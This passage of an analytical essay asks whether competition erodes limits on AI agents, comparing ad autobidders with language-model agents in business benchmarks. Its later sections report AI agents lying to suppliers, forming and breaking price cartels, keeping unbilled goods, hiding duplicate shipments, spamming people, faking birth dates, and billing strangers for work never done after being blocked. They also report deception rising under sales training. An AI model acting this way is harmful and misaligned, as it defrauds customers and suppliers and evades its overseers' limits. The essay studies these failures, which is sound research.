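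Christiano doubted that companies with well-aligned AI would end up there, since they could invest as aggressively as anyone and still use the proceeds for their shareholders. He considered an AI misaligned if it kept its board content while drifting away from what the board really wanted. In the same discussion, Shulman said that a few governments control enough of the world's economy to force a slowdown, and would want one if their own AI advisers warned them of extinction.

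Critch agreed that supporting humans would be a very small burden in the long run, but argued that the burden could be much larger while AI is spreading. Companies could gain many advantages by neglecting human concerns, each too small to alarm regulators, and these would add up. Groups that wanted more influence might also find it easiest to copy the most ruthless companies or invest in them, which would make such companies more common. Christiano asked why ruthless companies would be better at gaining influence, and the two did not resolve the question. Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that a race of this kind between two or more cultures would end in human extinction this century.

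Christiano's reply is convincing for limits that put a company at little disadvantage. Critch's example shows that human supervision may not be one of them. If an AI chief executive can make thousands of decisions in the time a board needs to discuss one, regular meetings slow the company down a great deal. An advertising budget causes no such delay, because the advertiser sets it once and the software can then bid without waiting for a person.

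### How a sceptic would explain autobidders

A sceptic would say that autobidders keep their limits because outside constraints hold them in place. None of the writers above makes this argument about bidding software, but it follows from what they say. Because an autobidder can only submit bids, it cannot rewrite its own objective as Armstrong's satisficer does, or alter the sales records as Christiano's coding AI might. Google's billing caps and the advertiser's budget limit its spending from outside.

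Hendrycks concluded that safeguards inside an AI are necessary but need support from outside, and an autobidder has plenty of outside support. The ad market also resembles a mild form of the remedy Carlsmith discusses, because the platform can restrain competition by writing the auction rules and offering a menu of bidding strategies, without anything like the powers of a world government. On this account, autobidders show that limits can last in a market that somebody controls, and a sceptic can accept this while still believing that competition wears limits away where nobody is in control.

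The explanation is plausible, but it could be made to fit any outcome. Because every agent works under some outside restraint, a sceptic can always credit surviving limits to restraint and blame lost ones on competition. To be testable, the explanation has to predict which limits will be lost. The obvious prediction is that whoever controls a limit will loosen it if doing so is profitable.

Advertisers are in that position, since they can raise a budget or remove a cost target at any time. Many keep their targets, and Adalysis found targets more often in larger campaigns, which counts against the prediction. But a sceptic could reply that advertisers can keep a limit and still loosen it. If a shop that profits from advertising raises its daily budget from $100 to $1,000, the bidder still has a budget, but one that restrains it much less.

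## Whether a bidder with a cost target is modest at all

Raising a budget loosens a bidder's limit, but a cost target can be loose from the start because it doesn't cap total spending. This matters for the premise that autobidders have bounded objectives. If a bidder with a cost target competes as hard as one with no limit, its survival is poor evidence that restrained bidders can survive.

### Three sales at different prices

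Suppose a sale is worth $10 to a shop before advertising costs, and its software can buy three sales, at $4, $8 and $13. (Real bidders buy ad spaces that only sometimes lead to a sale, but assuming they always do keeps the arithmetic simple.) A profit maximiser buys the sales at $4 and $8, spends $12 and makes a profit of $8. It skips the $13 sale, which would lose $3.

A value maximiser with a $10 target buys all three sales. It spends $25, an average of $8.33 per sale, and the shop's profit falls to $5. It can buy the expensive sale because the cheap ones keep the average below the target.

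Under second-price rules, the $13 is the highest bid that any rival made for that sale, so a rival that would gain $13 from the sale loses it to a shop that gains only $10. A profit maximiser would have dropped out at $10, but the shop's software could have paid up to $18, because three sales at a $10 target allow $30 of spending and the cheaper two used up $12.

With a target of $6, the same software buys only the two cheaper sales, as the profit maximiser does. With a target of $5, it buys one sale and makes $6. How hard the bidder competes depends much more on the target the advertiser enters than on whether the software maximises value or profit.

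A shop that wanted profit and knew these prices would choose a target of at least $6 and less than $8.33. Its limited bidder would then make the same purchases as a profit maximiser with no limit. In practice, prices move and the purchases stop matching. If the most expensive sale drops to $9, it becomes worth buying, but a bidder with a $6 target can't buy it because its average cost per sale would be $7. If the price is $11, a bidder with an $8 target buys the sale at a loss of $1.

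Overbidding of this kind is normal for a value maximiser. In the bidding formula that Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and Mehta derived in 2019, β is zero when the budget has room to spare, and the best bid becomes

> vⱼ × (T + 1/γ)

If the target T is $10 and winning one more sale would take $5 of extra leeway, then 1/γ is $5 and the software bids $15 for a sale that is certain. Whenever the target constrains the bidder, it bids more than the target for a sale. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) describes the same behaviour using the multiplier that the software applies to its values. A multiplier of 1 would give the most profit, but a value maximiser picks the largest multiplier its required return allows, even if it then pays more for some items than they are worth.

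The leeway for this comes from ads that nobody else wants much. Deng, Mao and colleagues explain in *Autobidder's Dilemma* that a bidder may win such ads for far less than their value. A value maximiser can use the savings only to bid far above value somewhere else. They found that the worst-case efficiency of a first-price market falls as bidding software gets better at varying its bids between parts of the market. Better software benefits each advertiser, given what the others do, but may leave the market as a whole worse off.

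### When a seller posts a fixed price

Why the number matters is easiest to see when there is no auction. In *Revenue Guarantee of Anonymous Pricing for Mixed Bidders*, Jiang and Skoulakis (2026) studied a seller who posts one price for everyone. They proved that for any value maximiser with a required return, there is a profit maximiser with different valuations that buys as often as the value maximiser does at every price.

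Suppose an ad space costs $12 and its value to an advertiser is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $20. A profit maximiser buys if the space is worth at least $12, which happens 40% of the time. A value maximiser that only has to get its money back buys whenever the space is worth at least $4, because spaces worth between $4 and $20 are worth $12 on average. It buys 80% of the time. But if the advertiser requires $1.50 of value for each dollar spent, the average has to be $18, so the bidder buys only spaces worth at least $16, which is 20% of them.

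At any price, the value maximiser with the loose requirement buys as often as a profit maximiser whose values range from $10 to $20. With the strict requirement, it buys as often as one whose values range from about $6.67 to $13.33. A seller who sees only the purchases can't tell a value maximiser with the loose requirement from a profit maximiser that values the ads more.

For each ad space on offer, however, the profit maximiser earns its advertiser an average profit of $1.60, the strict value maximiser earns $1.20 and the loose one earns nothing. A bidder can therefore buy many ad spaces while earning its advertiser little or no profit.

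The equivalence holds for posted prices but not for auctions in general. Jiang and Skoulakis give an example in which a seller facing value maximisers earns less by running a first-price auction than by posting the auction's minimum price. This cannot happen if all buyers are profit maximisers.

### Markets with both kinds of bidder

Auction theorists usually judge a mixed market by its *price of anarchy*, which compares the total value at the worst stable point with the highest possible total.

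In the first-price model that Deng and colleagues used for their 46% guarantee, any number of bidders compete in several auctions at once. The value maximisers must not expect to pay more in total than the value they receive. The exact guarantee is

> the minimum, over t from 0 to 1, of (1 + t ln t) / (2 − t + t ln t) ≈ 0.457

The proof varies t to find the worst case, which occurs when t is about 0.16. Nobody can improve on this guarantee for the model as a whole, because Deng and colleagues also constructed a market with two bidders and two auctions whose outcome is exactly this bad. The guarantee is 0.5 if all the bidders are value maximisers and about 0.865 if all are profit maximisers with independent values.

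Deng and colleagues blame the loss mainly on overbidding by value maximisers. Their simplest example has two shops, both using value maximisers, and two ads. The first ad is worth $1 to shop A and nothing to shop B. The second is worth 99 cents to B and nothing to A. Shop A gets the first ad for free, since B doesn't want it, and then bids $1 for the second. A's limit allows this because it has spent $1 in total and received $1 of value. B can't match the bid without breaking its own limit. The two ads therefore produce $1 of value instead of $1.99. The example is artificial, since A has no reason to want the second ad, but nothing in a value maximiser's goal stops it from buying such an ad when it has money to spare.

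With the adjustment for required returns, an ad that brings in $20 of sales counts as $10 if the advertiser requires $2 back for every $1 spent. Deng and colleagues point out that an auction cannot distinguish this advertiser from one with lower values and a looser requirement if their adjusted values are equal.

Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothness Meets Autobidding*, confirmed the mixed-market result and extended it to bidders between the two extremes, meaning bidders that count a dollar of payment as only a fraction of a dollar of value. The guarantee is one half if no bidder's fraction is above 0.79, and it falls gradually to the mixed-market figure as the highest fraction approaches 1. Their result also covers software that learns how to bid from experience and never settles on fixed bids.

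In second-price auctions with value maximisers, every stable point provides at least half of the best possible value. Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* that it is NP-hard to decide whether a particular market has a stable point that provides even slightly more than half, which means that no known method can do so efficiently in every case.

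None of these results shows who would stay in business. The models fix the bidders and their limits in advance, so nobody enters the market, goes bankrupt or changes a target. The total also includes whatever advertisers pay the platform, so it could be as high as possible even if no advertiser made a profit.

Survival depends more directly on profit, and in the three-sale example the more aggressive bidder earned $5 instead of $8. If that were typical and rivals did not react, firms that used loose targets would gradually lose ground to firms that maximised profit.

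### Why an owner might not want a profit maximiser

Economists call it *strategic delegation* when an owner hands decisions to somebody with different aims in order to change how rivals behave. John Vickers's 1985 article *Delegation and the theory of the firm* pointed out that, when firms react to one another, the most profitable firm need not be one that aims for profit.

In his example, firm B has a monopoly and firm A is deciding whether to enter the market. Entry is profitable for A only if B does not fight it. Once A has entered, fighting would cost B more than sharing the market, so A expects profit-seeking managers to give way. But if A knows that B's managers would rather fight, it stays out, and B keeps its monopoly and makes more money than it would under profit-seeking managers.

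Fershtman and Judd (1987) applied the idea to managers' pay in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*. When firms compete by choosing how much to produce, each owner pays the manager more for extra output than the output adds to the firm's profit. The manager then produces more than a profit maximiser would, and rivals cut back to avoid pushing the price down further.

Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, found the same incentive when the "manager" is software. Put in dollars, their example has two firms that make the same product for 50 cents a unit. The price starts at $1 and falls by 10 cents for every 100,000 units the firms produce together. Each firm enters its cost into a program, which learns from repeated play how much to produce. A firm can manipulate its own program by entering a cost lower than its real one.

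| Costs entered | Units produced | Price | Actual profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both enter 50 cents (the truth) | 167,000 each | 67 cents | $27,800 each |
| One enters 37.5 cents, the other 50 cents | 250,000 and 125,000 | 62.5 cents | $31,250 and $15,625 |
| Both enter 40 cents | 200,000 each | 60 cents | $20,000 each |

The lie makes the firm's program produce too much, and the other program cuts its output by a quarter, which raises the lying firm's profit by an eighth. But its rival has the same incentive to lie. When each firm has chosen its best lie given the other's, both enter 40 cents and earn 28% less than if both had told the truth.

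The strategy works only if rivals retreat when they face aggression. Fershtman and Judd found the opposite pattern among firms that sell differentiated products and compete on price. Owners of these firms reward managers less than the firm's marginal profit to make them less aggressive, because a firm that keeps its price up encourages its rivals to do the same. This is the best support that strategic delegation offers for restraint, since it shows that in some markets a firm does better with an agent that competes less hard than a profit maximiser.

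Rivals also have to know, or at least learn, what the agent will do. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed that a secret contract gives no strategic advantage under certain standard assumptions, although he thought those assumptions would often fail in practice. *On Credible Delegation by Oligopolists* goes further, arguing that manufacturers that sell through independent distributors lose the advantage unless they can prove they have no hidden agreements. Such proof is almost impossible, so it concludes that they must have other reasons for delegating. Software may partly avoid this problem. In Kolumbus and Nisan's model, the rival's program never sees the false cost, but it reacts to the resulting output.

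Laboratory evidence is not very encouraging either. In *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* (2000), owners could pay managers for profit alone or add a bonus for sales. Theory predicted they would choose the bonus, but they rarely did. Their choice made sense because managers whose contracts differed did not behave as predicted, so the bonus did not pay off.

### Whether delegation explains cost targets

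None of this work on delegation shows that advertisers choose cost targets to make rivals retreat. In an ad auction, a retreat would depend on the rivals' limits. A profit maximiser with no budget limit has no good reason to retreat in a second-price auction, since its best bid is what the ad is worth to it, whatever others do. A rival with a fixed budget is more vulnerable, because if the shop bids more on everything, the rival pays more for the ads it still wins, runs out of money sooner and leaves later ads uncontested.

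Suppose this lowers the price of the shop's second sale from $8 to $4. A bidder with a $10 target then pays $21 for all three sales and makes $9, which is more than the profit maximiser made at the original prices. If the rival had a large budget, the shop would just lose money on the third sale.

An advertiser can also gain by entering a limit below its true one. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth, 2023) gives a second-price example in which two advertisers, with budgets of $20 and $49, compete for four ads. If both report their budgets truthfully, one stable outcome gives the smaller advertiser two ads, worth a total of 42.1 to it, for $19.11. If it reports a budget of only $10, it can no longer afford that outcome. The only stable outcome left gives it three ads, worth a total of 72.1, for $10.

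In the second outcome, the smaller advertiser's software raises its bids from 70% of each ad's value to the full value, while the larger advertiser's bids fall from 91% of value to about 22%. A lower budget went together with more aggressive bidding. Alimohammadi and colleagues expect advertisers to have little reason to misreport their limits when competition is intense for every ad, so this may be uncommon in crowded markets. Still, a low limit does not prove that an advertiser wants less or guarantee that its software will bid less.

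Strategic delegation is one reason profit-seeking firms might keep using agents that do not maximise profit, which counts against the idea that competition must push every AI agent toward its owner's ultimate goal. But when rivals back off in response to aggression, the agents that do well are more aggressive than profit maximisers. Value maximisers may have lasted for this reason, and if so, their survival is not evidence that modest agents survive.

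### Which kind of limit the ad market has tested

A bidder with limited spending and a bidder with a limited goal can behave identically in a small market. In the earlier example, with sales at $4, $8 and $13, three different bidders would each buy all three sales for $25 in total: one with a $10 cost target, one with a $25 budget and no cost target, and a satisficer that seeks three sales and no more.

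If the market doubles, so that there are two sales at each price, the bidder with the cost target buys all six and spends $50. The bidder with the budget buys four for $24 and would buy more if it could afford to. The satisficer still buys three and, if it picks the cheapest, spends $16.

Most autobidders resemble the bidders with a cost target or a budget. Advertisers have used both for many years, which is good evidence that limits on spending can persist in a competitive market, but not that those limits are tight. Since Google's change of August 2026, the choice of target matters more in campaigns with a tight budget.

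Few autobidders are satisficers, so the ad market has hardly tested limits on ambition. A shop whose software stopped at 300 sales a month would give up profit whenever a 301st sale was available for less than it was worth, and a rival could take that sale. Nineteen years of Target CPA do not show whether shops would keep using a bidder like that.

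## What a bidder can do compared with what a general agent can do

The ad market limits what an autobidder can do far more strictly than how much it tries to achieve. An autobidder's *action space*, the set of actions available to it, contains only bids. It cannot lie to a supplier, email a rival to agree on prices, start a second business or argue for a larger budget.

A general AI agent can do all of these things. In recent experiments, language models have run simulated and real businesses, and some lied to suppliers, joined price cartels or billed strangers for work they hadn't done. Autobidders haven't done any of this, but they have never had the opportunity to.

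### Good conduct when bad conduct is impossible

An observation supports one explanation over another only if the first makes it more likely. Suppose somebody wants to know whether an agent has modest aims or ruthless ones, and sees it go a year without lying. By Bayes' rule,

> odds of modest aims afterwards = odds beforehand × P(no lies | modest) / P(no lies | ruthless)

An autobidder will go a year without lying whether its aims are modest or ruthless. The probability of an honest year is therefore 1 in both cases, and observing one doesn't change the odds that its aims are modest. For an agent that can send email, an honest year would be informative. If a ruthless agent had a 10% chance of going a year without lying and a modest one had a 90% chance, an honest year would multiply the odds of modest aims by nine.

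Hendrycks expected companies to get ahead by loosening their agents' side-constraints, but an advertiser would gain very little from this because a bidder could break very few laws. Bidders with strict and loose constraints would mostly submit the same bids, and when the bids are the same, even a fiercely competitive auction can't favour one bidder over the other.

A bidder can still do some harm. It can drain a rival's budget by bidding more on everything, and two bidders could in principle end up keeping their bids low against each other without communicating. But neither can propose a deal or threaten the other if it refuses.

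Someone who favours the optimistic reading could argue that this narrowness is encouraging, because advertisers have relied for nineteen years on a tool that does one thing, roughly as Drexler's picture of bounded services would predict. That argument is fair as long as advertisers see no profit in giving control to a system with more options.

### What can go wrong with nothing but a bid

A narrow action space doesn't guarantee that the owner gets what it wants. Suppose a shoe shop counts newsletter sign-ups as conversions and sets a target of $10 each. On one website, sign-ups cost $10 and one in five subscribers later buys shoes. On another, they cost $4, but only one in fifty buys. With $1,000, the bidder can get 100 sign-ups and 20 customers from the first site, or 250 sign-ups and 5 customers from the second.

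A value maximiser buys the $4 sign-ups first. It stays well under its target while the shop pays $200 for each actual customer instead of $50. The bidder hasn't deceived anybody, because the shop told it to count sign-ups.

Software that learns by trial and error regularly satisfies the literal terms of a task while missing its purpose. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collected 26 anecdotes from machine learning research, many of them about this behavior. In one, a system playing a video game sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game to feign success. Like a bidder, that system had few actions available, but this did not prevent it from exploiting a loophole.

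The short list keeps the damage small and easy to describe. The shop can lose its budget on bad sign-ups, but it can fix the problem by counting purchases instead. It doesn't have to wonder what else the bidder did during the year.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

The clearest contrast with a bidder comes from *Vending-Bench 2*, a benchmark from Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses. A language model runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a year, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It looks for wholesalers online, orders stock by email, fills the machine and sets the prices. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or try a bait-and-switch, and even honest ones expect to haggle. Unhappy customers write in for refunds. A model that fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row goes out of business.

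In a second version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. They can write to one another, trade and cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each one separately.

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) introduced the original test partly to measure whether models can acquire capital, an ability that many scenarios of dangerous AI require. In early 2025, every model failed in some runs, for instance because it misread a delivery schedule or forgot what it had ordered. Models from late 2026 are much better at the task.

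Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) covers new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each model ran the business alone six times, then all three competed in four Arena games.

| Model | Average final balance alone | Average final balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

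None of the three colluded on prices, but all three deceived suppliers. Models often misremember prices, so Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model was working from or the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose.

In one run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price. It then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched the invented price. In another run, it multiplied the prices it had actually paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as its old supplier's price list. Grok 4.7 also made up competing quotes, and its notes included a policy of keeping quiet about duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't been charged for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw.

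An autobidder has no equivalent of any of these moves. It can't tell the auction that another website charges less.

An agent can succeed at this game without lying, though. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, never lied in Andon Labs' tests, and its solo average of $15,515 is the highest of all. This is evidence that honesty need not be a serious handicap, but it is not conclusive. Astra may just be a better manager, and nobody has compared it with a version of itself that was willing to lie.

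### Agreements made and broken

The Arena round of July 2026 looked worse. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a market shared by Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The models emailed one another under pseudonyms and began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi broke one. Opus 5 also tried to set itself up as a wholesaler without being asked.

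The minimum price was a limit that the agents set for themselves, and nobody enforced it. Its quick failure, which in this case benefited the customers, fits the sceptic's view that limits last when somebody outside enforces them.

Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. By September the pattern had changed, and Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. Opus 5.5 could have colluded and chose not to, which is a kind of evidence that autobidders can't provide. The two models had the same job and much the same tools, so the difference probably comes from how Anthropic trained them.

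Training also appears to explain an earlier change. Novak (2026), in *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day*, reports that Anthropic removed some training on business skills and on resisting hostile agents before it released Opus 4.8, which then did worse than Opus 4.6 at running the vending machine. According to Andon Labs, the removed training had contributed to both the dishonest dealings and the earnings.

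If so, some honesty reduced earnings. Opus 5.5 also earned less alone than Opus 5, which averaged $11,182. But Andon Labs' leaderboard lists Opus 5's average as plus or minus about $2,100, which is more than the gap between the two models, and successive models differ in many ways besides their willingness to collude.

### Agents with real bank accounts

Two other experiments from 2026 replaced the simulated suppliers and customers with real people. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they sent 2,797 spam emails and earned nothing. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and wrote to them repeatedly. Most of the models were deliberately idle for more than half the time.

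One model, Qwen 3.8, sent so much email that its providers blocked it. It then used the payment company Stripe to bill strangers more than $12,000 for work it had never done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices at once. When an agent has many possible actions, blocking one may only lead it to cause problems through another. A bidder has no other action to try if an ad platform blocks its bids.

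The latest results come from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which appeared in December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real businesses, and all fifteen lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business received $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting, a browser, email and the ability to create further agents. The rules banned cold outreach and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours.

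GPT-6.2 Astra came first by losing the least, an average of $89 per business. It sold nothing, spent only $65 per business on advertising and turned away customers it could have served. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales but advertised heavily and lost $203 per business. Neon lost $256 and twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms, which Fable refused to do.

Astra's task was to make as much profit as it could, and it concluded that doing nothing was the most profitable plan. Anyone who saw only the accounts might take it for a satisficer, which shows the risk of inferring an agent's aims from its behaviour. 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese report on the test, adds that Astra chose this plan more out of pessimism than because of data.

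Faisal mentions no spam or fake invoices among these businesses. The two experiments used different models, amounts of money and platforms, so we can't tell whether the ban on cold outreach made the difference. If it did, that would be a good sign for simple limits on means.

### Moloch's Bargain

An agent doesn't need a bank account or a long list of tools to deceive people. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Llama and Qwen, to do one thing, which was to write a sales pitch for a product. ("Moloch" is a common nickname for competition that leaves everybody worse off.)

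During training, the model read a real product description and wrote two pitches. Another language model played twenty customers, each with its own personality, who chose the pitch they preferred. El and Zou trained the model to write more like the winning pitch and, in the more complex of their two methods, also to predict the customers' comments. They instructed the models throughout to stay truthful.

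Their headline result is that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure measures wins in head-to-head contests, not sales volume. After training by the simpler method, Llama's pitches won about 56.3% of contests against those of the untrained model, which is 6.3 percentage points above an even split. The share of Llama's pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, a relative increase of 14.0% but only about three more pitches in every thousand.

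The two figures also come from different training methods:

| Llama's training | Wins above an even split | Relative rise in misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|
| Winning pitches only | 6.3 points | 5.7% |
| Winning pitches and comments | 5.9 points | 14.0% |

Qwen's results fit less well with the idea that models trade truthfulness for success. Its pitches won at most half a percentage point more than an even split, yet its rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43% with one training method and 1.27% with the other. The increase looks more like a result of careless training than of a market that rewards lies.

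Training made the model's text more persuasive, at least for Llama. In El and Zou's comparisons of paired descriptions, people preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The deception could be as ordinary as one trained model's claim that a watch case was silicone, when silicone appeared nowhere in the product description.

This experiment suggests that what an action can express matters more than how many kinds of action an agent has. A model that writes pitches has only one kind of action, as a bidder does, but its pitches contain statements that a customer may believe, whereas a bid is a number that the auction compares with other numbers.

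The instruction to be truthful was also a limit on how the models could compete, and they followed it less well after training than before. The decline was small, and the models were small. Still, this is about the most direct evidence so far that training for competitive success can weaken a limit that exists only as words in an instruction. Such training does not affect a budget cap in Google's billing system.

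### More actions, but the same unlimited goal

The agents in these experiments had far more freedom of action than a bidder has, but none of the experiments compared agents that had a bounded objective, meaning one with a point at which to stop, with agents that did not. Andon Labs tells each model that its primary goal is to maximise profit and that it will be judged "solely" on its bank balance. Bottleneck Labs asked for as much money as possible, and El and Zou rewarded whichever pitch won.

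This makes the comparison with autobidders fairer in one respect. A typical autobidder also seeks as much as it can get within its limits, and a vending agent is limited too, since it can't spend money it doesn't have. Their goals are similar, but the vending agent has many more ways to pursue them. The experiments therefore suggest that autobidders behave well largely because they can take few actions. They can't show whether a bounded goal would have made the vending agents behave better, or whether it would have made them lose the market.

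Language models learn from human writing, which is full of haggling and bluffing, while a bidder learns from auction records and could not use an email account. A vending agent, unlike a bidder, can also use this month's profit to buy next month's stock.

According to Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson, cited in Vending Times, it is unclear whether the models in the vending tests recognise that they are in an experiment. If they do, their lies might be closer to bluffing in a board game. But players of a bluffing game have all agreed to it, and Qwen's invoices went to real people. A model that took an instruction to maximise profit as permission to lie could also do the same in a real job.

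### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have compared agents with limited and unlimited goals in the same market, although the Arena would need only small changes to test this. The same model would run every machine, so that differences in skill could not explain the result. In each game, one agent would have an unlimited goal and the other a limited one, such as spending no more than $200 a week on stock, not expanding further once its balance reaches $5,000, or making no false statements.

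These limits need separate trials, and the final balance is not always the right measure. An agent that stops at $5,000 will end the year with less money than one that carries on, so its trial should test whether it reaches $5,000 and stays in business while a rival with no such limit undercuts its prices. For a ban on lying, the final balance is a better measure, together with a count of how often the agent broke the ban.

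The experimenter would also vary which actions the agents could take. In half of the games they could write to anybody, and in the other half they could only set prices and order from a fixed list. If limited agents kept up in the restricted games but fell behind in the open ones, the success of autobidders would be a poor guide to general agents. If they kept up in both, the case for optimism would be much stronger than it is now.

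Four games would not be enough. Suppose a limit costs an agent $1,000 a year on average, and each agent's results vary with a standard deviation of $2,000. The experimenter would need about 63 games, each with one limited and one unlimited agent, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Those games would take 126 simulated agent-years. A solo year with GPT-6 Sol costs Andon Labs $104 in fees, so if a year in the Arena costs about the same per agent, testing one kind of limit would cost roughly $13,000.

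### Language models in the ad account

Advertising may soon supply some of this evidence, because language models are starting to manage the accounts in which autobidders work. In *What Happens To PPC When You Stop Managing Google Ads* (PPC is pay-per-click advertising), Vallaeys (2026) describes connectors that link AI agents to Google Ads. An agent can use them to pause whole campaigns and draft emails to clients without anyone opening Google's interface. Vallaeys compares this with 2012, when advertisers began to run small scripts on their accounts, and treats that period as a lesson in what happens without guardrails.

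A bidder can lower its bid on a keyword that sells badly, but it can't write to the client. An agent that drafts emails to the client can explain a bad month in a flattering way or recommend a larger budget. It is an open question whether agents do this in practice, and a person may read every draft before it goes out.

More ordinary mistakes also do more damage when a general agent makes them. *Building an AI agent for ad management* (Newman, 2026) lists confident mistakes, noisy alerts and conversion lag (the delay between a click and the resulting sale) as the difficulties of building such an agent. Suppose a campaign with a target of $10 per sale has spent $200 and recorded 10 sales, an apparent cost of $20 each. If another 12 sales from the same clicks arrive during the next week, the true cost is about $9. A bidder that misjudged the delay would bid too low for a few days, while an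 agent could shut down the campaign and tell the client that the campaign had failed.

Andon Labs' fifteen businesses already worked partly in this way. The models decided how much of their $1,000 to spend on Google Ads, which Faisal reports brought in all 12 of their sales. Astra spent cautiously on advertising, while Fable spent heavily. An autobidder works within a budget that somebody else has set, but an agent that runs the whole account can also set the budget.

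## Who owns the bidder and who sets its limits

An advertiser chooses the budget and the target but rarely owns the software that bids for it. Google and Kuaishou both run the auction and supply the bidder, and they earn more when advertisers spend more, so their interests can conflict with the advertiser's.

This gives the sceptic another explanation for why Target CPA has lasted nineteen years. Limits may have lasted because the platform chose to sell them. If so, bidders with limits never had to beat bidders without them.

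### Why a platform would sell limits

A platform that earns more from higher spending can still have a reason to offer limits, because a cost target can make an advertiser willing to spend more. Suppose a shoe shop earns $15 on each sale before advertising and caps its advertising at $100 a day because it fears a runaway bill. If it comes to trust the software to keep the average cost per sale at $10, the cap only prevents profitable sales. Without the cap, the shop might spend $300 on a day when thirty customers want to buy shoes.

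In its notice about the August 2026 bidding change, Google recommends a daily budget "comfortably higher" than the campaign's average daily spend. If an advertiser follows this advice, the budget no longer restrains the bidder, and only the cost target does.

Advertisers may well want targets too, since a platform does better by selling something its customers value. Telling the two explanations apart requires a case where a more restrained bidder would benefit advertisers but not the platform. The August change is the best recent example.

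### The change of August 17, 2026

Until August, Google's software lowered its bids when a campaign with a cost target kept running out of budget, to make the money last. The lower bids bought cheaper sales, so the campaign's cost per sale could end up well below its target. The software now bids closer to the target, which is why the cost per sale in Google's example drifts from $5 toward the $10 target. *Google optimises its own revenue. Advertisers have to optimise theirs* (Rijo, 2026) gives an equivalent example for return targets, in which a campaign with a 200% target and a return of about 400% drifts back toward 200%.

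If the shop in the first example spends $100 a day and the drift goes all the way, the result is:

| | Before | After, if the shop changes nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Daily budget | $100 | $100 |
| Target cost per sale | $10 | $10 |
| Actual cost per sale | $5 | $10 |
| Sales per day | 20 | 10 |

The bidder stays within both limits in both columns. Google kept the limits the same but changed what the software does within them. The bidder now wins fewer sales than the limits allow, since 20 sales for $100 also satisfied them.

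The return example can be worse for an advertiser. Suppose a shop keeps 40 cents of each dollar of sales before it pays for advertising. At a 400% return, $100 of advertising brings in $400 of sales and leaves a profit of $60. At 200%, it brings in $200 of sales and the shop loses $20. The shop should not have entered 200% as its target, but the mistake cost it nothing as long as a tight budget held the bids down.

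The change is fairly narrow. According to Google's FAQ, it does not affect campaigns with enough budget, and the auction works as before. Hotel and display campaigns already worked this way. Google did not alter anyone's target or budget, and from July 6 it offered a tool that could lower a target to match the campaign's recent cost. Google promised that a campaign that lowered its target from $10 to $5 would keep paying close to $5. The tool does not suggest a target for campaigns with fewer than seven conversions, so the smallest advertisers had to work out their own.

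The change did not help campaigns that were missing their targets. Rijo reports that Greg Finn, of the marketing agency Cypress North, asked Google's liaison to advertisers, Ginny Marvin, about a campaign with a $100 target whose conversions cost $125, and Marvin said the change would not help it. There is an innocent explanation, since Google was removing a reduction in bids that existed only because budgets were tight, and a campaign whose conversions cost more than its target has some other problem, such as poor predictions. Still, an advertiser who did nothing could only end up paying the same or more per sale.

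### How much slack disappeared

The best measurements come from Smarter Ecommerce, a company that manages Google ads for retailers. *Budget-limited campaigns lost their 20% ROAS surplus in 3 weeks, smec finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's median budget-limited campaign had been exceeding its return target by about 20%, but within three weeks was roughly matching it. For a campaign with a 400% target, that means $100 of advertising brought in about $400 of sales instead of $480.

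The loss is much smaller than in Google's own example, but it came quickly. At one British homeware retailer, the price of a click rose from about 17p to 27p in a week. PPC Land's *Google today forces overperforming CPAs up across 5 campaign types* (2026) had described a gradual rollout over several weeks, but Google finished it on August 27 (Schwartz, 2026, *Google's August 17 Target-Based Bidding Update Finished August 27*). All the performance figures come from one company's analysis of campaigns it has access to, so they may not hold for other kinds of advertisers.

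Some of what these campaigns lost went to their rivals. Mike Ryan of Smarter Ecommerce, whose charts appear in Schwartz (2026), *Data On Google Ads August 17 Bidding Update*, found that click prices rose for campaigns with tight budgets, while cheap clicks became available to campaigns without tight budgets.

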